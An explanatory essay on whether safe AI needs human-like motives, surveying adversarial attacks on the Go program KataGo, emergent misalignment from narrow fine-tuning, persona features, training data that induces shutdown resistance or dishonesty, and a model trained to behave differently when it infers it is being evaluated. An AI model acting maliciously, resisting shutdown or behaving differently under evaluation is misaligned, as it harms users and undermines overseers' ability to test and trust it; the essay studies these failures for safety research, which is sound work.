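In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) agrees that AI systems may have strange motives but doubts that this makes disaster inevitable. He compares such systems to image classifiers, which sort pictures in somewhat non-human ways and misclassify adversarial images that would not fool people. Classifiers can still be reliable enough for practical use, even on pictures unlike their training data. He argues that a safe AI system likewise needs to behave safely on the dangerous inputs it actually encounters, not on every possible input.

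Carlsmith is responding to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a superintelligence with strange drives would remake the world to suit them. He accepts that strange drives would be disastrous in a system built to pursue long-term goals as hard as it could. He wants developers to instead build systems that follow instructions and refuse certain actions, such as resisting shutdown. Two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be trustworthy, and a system's idea of an unacceptable action might similarly be a little off without causing a catastrophe.

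The comparison with image classifiers has an important weakness. A classifier receives pictures that somebody else chose, while a planning system searches for the option that best serves its goal. Suppose the system and a person agree about which of a million possible plans are harmless, except for one harmful plan that the system judges harmless. If the system picked at random from the plans it judged harmless, it would almost never pick that one. But if that plan is also the most effective, perhaps because it ignores someone's safety, a system that looks for the most effective plan will pick it every time.

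Carlsmith acknowledges a version of this problem, in which a system with long-term goals finds a harmful strategy that its refusals happen not to cover. He concedes that strange motives are harder to predict, and calls relying on them in systems smarter than people "extremely dangerous". He disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mostly about whether relying on such motives could work at all. He also fairly points out that anyone who counts a chatbot's bizarre behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard should also count the many cases where models behave well in new situations.

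### A simple strategy that beats superhuman Go programs

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a deliberate search for a strong system's mistakes. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. The system was KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by playing against itself. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo.

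The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically puts its own chance of winning above 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. Letting KataGo search through more possible continuations helped, but not enough:

| Search steps KataGo made per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
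| 4,096 (already superhuman) | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

At ten million steps, a single move can take over an hour on a good home computer. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, but they clearly show that the weakness remains even with a lot of search.

Even amateurs can beat the attacker. People can also learn its strategy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and then beat a top KataGo bot over 90% of the time without a computer's help. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which normally makes it almost impossible to beat a strong opponent.

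Researchers know roughly where the error occurs but not exactly why. Wang and colleagues compared a ring with an almost identical position in which one stone broke the ring. A few parts of the network's 26th layer responded very differently to the two positions, and later training against the attack changed those same parts. KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that the network learned a local method of judging whether stones are safe because its convolutional design processes the board through small neighbourhoods. Such a method could work on ordinary groups but fail on large rings.

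In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether the convolutional design causes the weakness by training a strong Go program with a transformer instead. It had the same weakness, so that design cannot be the main cause. They suspect self-play, because a program that only plays copies of itself may rarely meet an opponent that exploits its weaknesses.

Tseng and colleagues also tested two kinds of extra training. KataGo's official training had begun to include games that started from ring positions, and the original attacker stopped winning. The researchers then trained new attackers against the improved program. In a separate experiment, they alternated between training the attacker and the defender for nine rounds.

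| Defence | New attack | Search steps per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (December 2023 version) | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions (May 2024 version) | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A long ring, from a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
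| Transformer design | A ring around small groups | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The newly trained attacker in the fourth row won only 4% of games when the defender used 4,096 steps. But the defended programs mostly learned to handle the particular rings they had seen, while a person who understands one ring can easily deal with the others.

KataGo's failure is unfamiliar because people would not make it, but they can understand it once they see it. The program seems to judge the safety of stones by a method that matches the human concept in normal games but not when the stones form a ring. Professionals and amateurs had played and studied with KataGo for years without exploiting this weakness, so Carlsmith could say that the program was reliable on the games people actually played. Yudkowsky could reply that the weakness was there all along and that a fairly small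 search found it.

The comparison with people is also slightly unfair, because nobody can search for a grandmaster's blind spots by playing millions of games while the grandmaster's habits stay fixed. Such a search might find some odd human weaknesses too, though a person would probably stop falling for the same trick after a few losses.

### Narrow training and broad changes

Go programs that learn from their own games may fail differently from language models, which learn from human writing. Researchers have studied language models' failures mainly through *fine-tuning*, further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions and sometimes expressed a wish to harm people. Betley and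 colleagues reported similar surprises in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025). A model trained to use outdated bird names began answering other questions as if it were the 19th century, saying, for instance, that the United States had 38 states.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training on bad advice about health, law or car repairs had the same effect as training on insecure code. After training on wrong car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o was asked for ways to make money quickly and suggested, among other things, robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model before and after fine-tuning. One feature that had become more active seemed to represent a toxic character. Strengthening it made the original model malicious, and weakening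 it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Training them on a couple of hundred harmless examples also reversed the change.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of such features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for text that activated the features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This suggests that the models had learned a human idea of a bad character, which fine-tuning then brought out.

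*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes a general explanation. A language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its training text, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Each fine-tuning example is then evidence about the assistant's character. Someone who secretly puts security holes in code is more likely to be malicious, and someone who uses old bird names is more likely to live in the 19th century. The account also explains why the wording of a request matters. If the user explicitly asks for insecure code, writing it is no longer a sign of malice, and a model trained on such examples does not become broadly misaligned.

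If this is right, the changes are surprising but not very alien, since a novelist might make the same inferences about a character. But Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour this explains. Something other than the assistant character might also influence what the model does, and it need not be human-like.

Other papers dispute the explanation or the effect itself. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that researchers can predict the changes from how the original model represents the training data, without supposing that it takes on a new character. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect depended heavily on minor properties of the data. A few good examples seemed to cure a model almost at once, largely because their responses differed in length from the bad ones. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that the same insecure-code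 training made versions of a model saved at some points in its original training more misaligned, and versions saved at other points slightly safer. This variation is hard to explain by a stable human theme such as "villain".

Overall scores may also make misalignment look more uniform than it is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight behaviours separately and found that models with similar overall scores could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed.

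### Can people predict the changes?

Even if people recognise a change afterwards, they may not see it coming. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that the spread of bad behaviour can follow a simple rule. They fine-tuned five models on examples of unsafe advice about one subject and measured how often the models gave unsafe advice about that subject (rate p) and about another (rate q). Across models and training settings, the two rates roughly followed

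Φ⁻¹(q) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The constants α and β depend on the two subjects. If α were −0.5 and β were 0.6, a model that gave unsafe medical advice half the time would give unsafe advice about home repairs about 31% of the time. If the medical rate rose to 84%, the home-repair rate would rise to about 54%.

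The rule is useful because people can apply it without decoding the network. It worked less well when Mukherjee and colleagues used it to predict a model they had left out of the fit. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the typical score was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for flattery. The rule also changes with which part of the network is trained. Unsafe behaviour spread less to other subjects when the researchers trained only the last three layers than when they trained only the first three.

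Predicting an effect from the training data alone is harder. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated search to build 6,575 small data sets. Each looks fairly ordinary but makes a model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. In one case, a model trained on everyday questions and answers began to apologise repeatedly when criticised.

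Ye and colleagues asked 21 machine-learning researchers to read some of the data sets and predict which behaviour each would produce. They named a correct behaviour 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A leading language model scored 86%, partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which about two thirds of the data sets caused. The search deliberately favoured surprising data, so the effects of ordinary training should be easier to predict. But surprising effects also occur by accident. Ye and colleagues cite a set of business-skills data that made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest when Anthropic trained the model on it.

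People can often recognise the behaviour a model ends up with but not how the training data produced it. Subliminal learning is an extreme case, in which number sequences that are hard to interpret pass on an easily understood preference for owls. However, these experiments mostly look for behaviours that people already have names for. A model might also change in ways that fit no familiar category, and tests for malice, flattery or distress would probably miss those changes.

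### What behavioural tests can settle

Testers can estimate how often a system fails even if they don't know how it works. For example, a system that fails once in every 1,000 cases has only about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 independent tests in a row (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So if a system passes all 3,000, testers can be fairly confident that its failure rate is below one in 1,000.

That conclusion holds only for cases like those in the test. KataGo would have passed a test of thousands of ordinary games and still lost nearly every game to the ring attack. Testers can search for failures, as Wang's team did, but finding none doesn't show that none exist.

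The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use, but a model that can tell the two apart may behave differently. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model on documents stating that it adds type hints (notes on what kind of data each part of a program handles) to its Python code only when it is being evaluated. The model then added them when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. Testers who saw only the evaluations might have expected type hints in ordinary use too. More tests of the same kind would not solve the problem, because the model could recognise those as well.

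Partial knowledge of the mechanism can help. Lindsey's team made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware of being tested. In the OpenAI experiments, researchers could sometimes tell from the toxic-character feature that training was making a model misaligned before this showed in its answers. These methods work only if researchers have found the right feature, which is harder if the concept behind a failure is unfamiliar.

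### Checking the answer instead of the network

For some tasks, people can check each answer without knowing how the network produced it. If a network factors 8,633 into 89 × 97, anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying, whether the network used a textbook method, a rotation or a lucky guess.

People can check even long and difficult mathematical proofs in the same way if the proofs are written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of that year's six International Mathematical Olympiad problems with proofs in Lean.

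People can trust a proof from AlphaProof without knowing how it found the proof, or even following the proof itself. They do need to make sure that the checking software works and that the statement in Lean matches the original problem. Both are far easier than explaining the network, and the same software can check proofs from any source.

But a correct proof is not evidence that the model will behave well in other tasks, and few tasks have such a reliable check. A doctor can't run a program that proves a treatment is best for a patient. Software is an intermediate case, since a computer can sometimes prove that a program meets a written specification, but somebody has to write the specification. People can write one for "this list is in alphabetical order", but nobody knows how to write one for "this plan harms no one", so people who ask an AI system for such a plan still depend on how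 the network represents harm.
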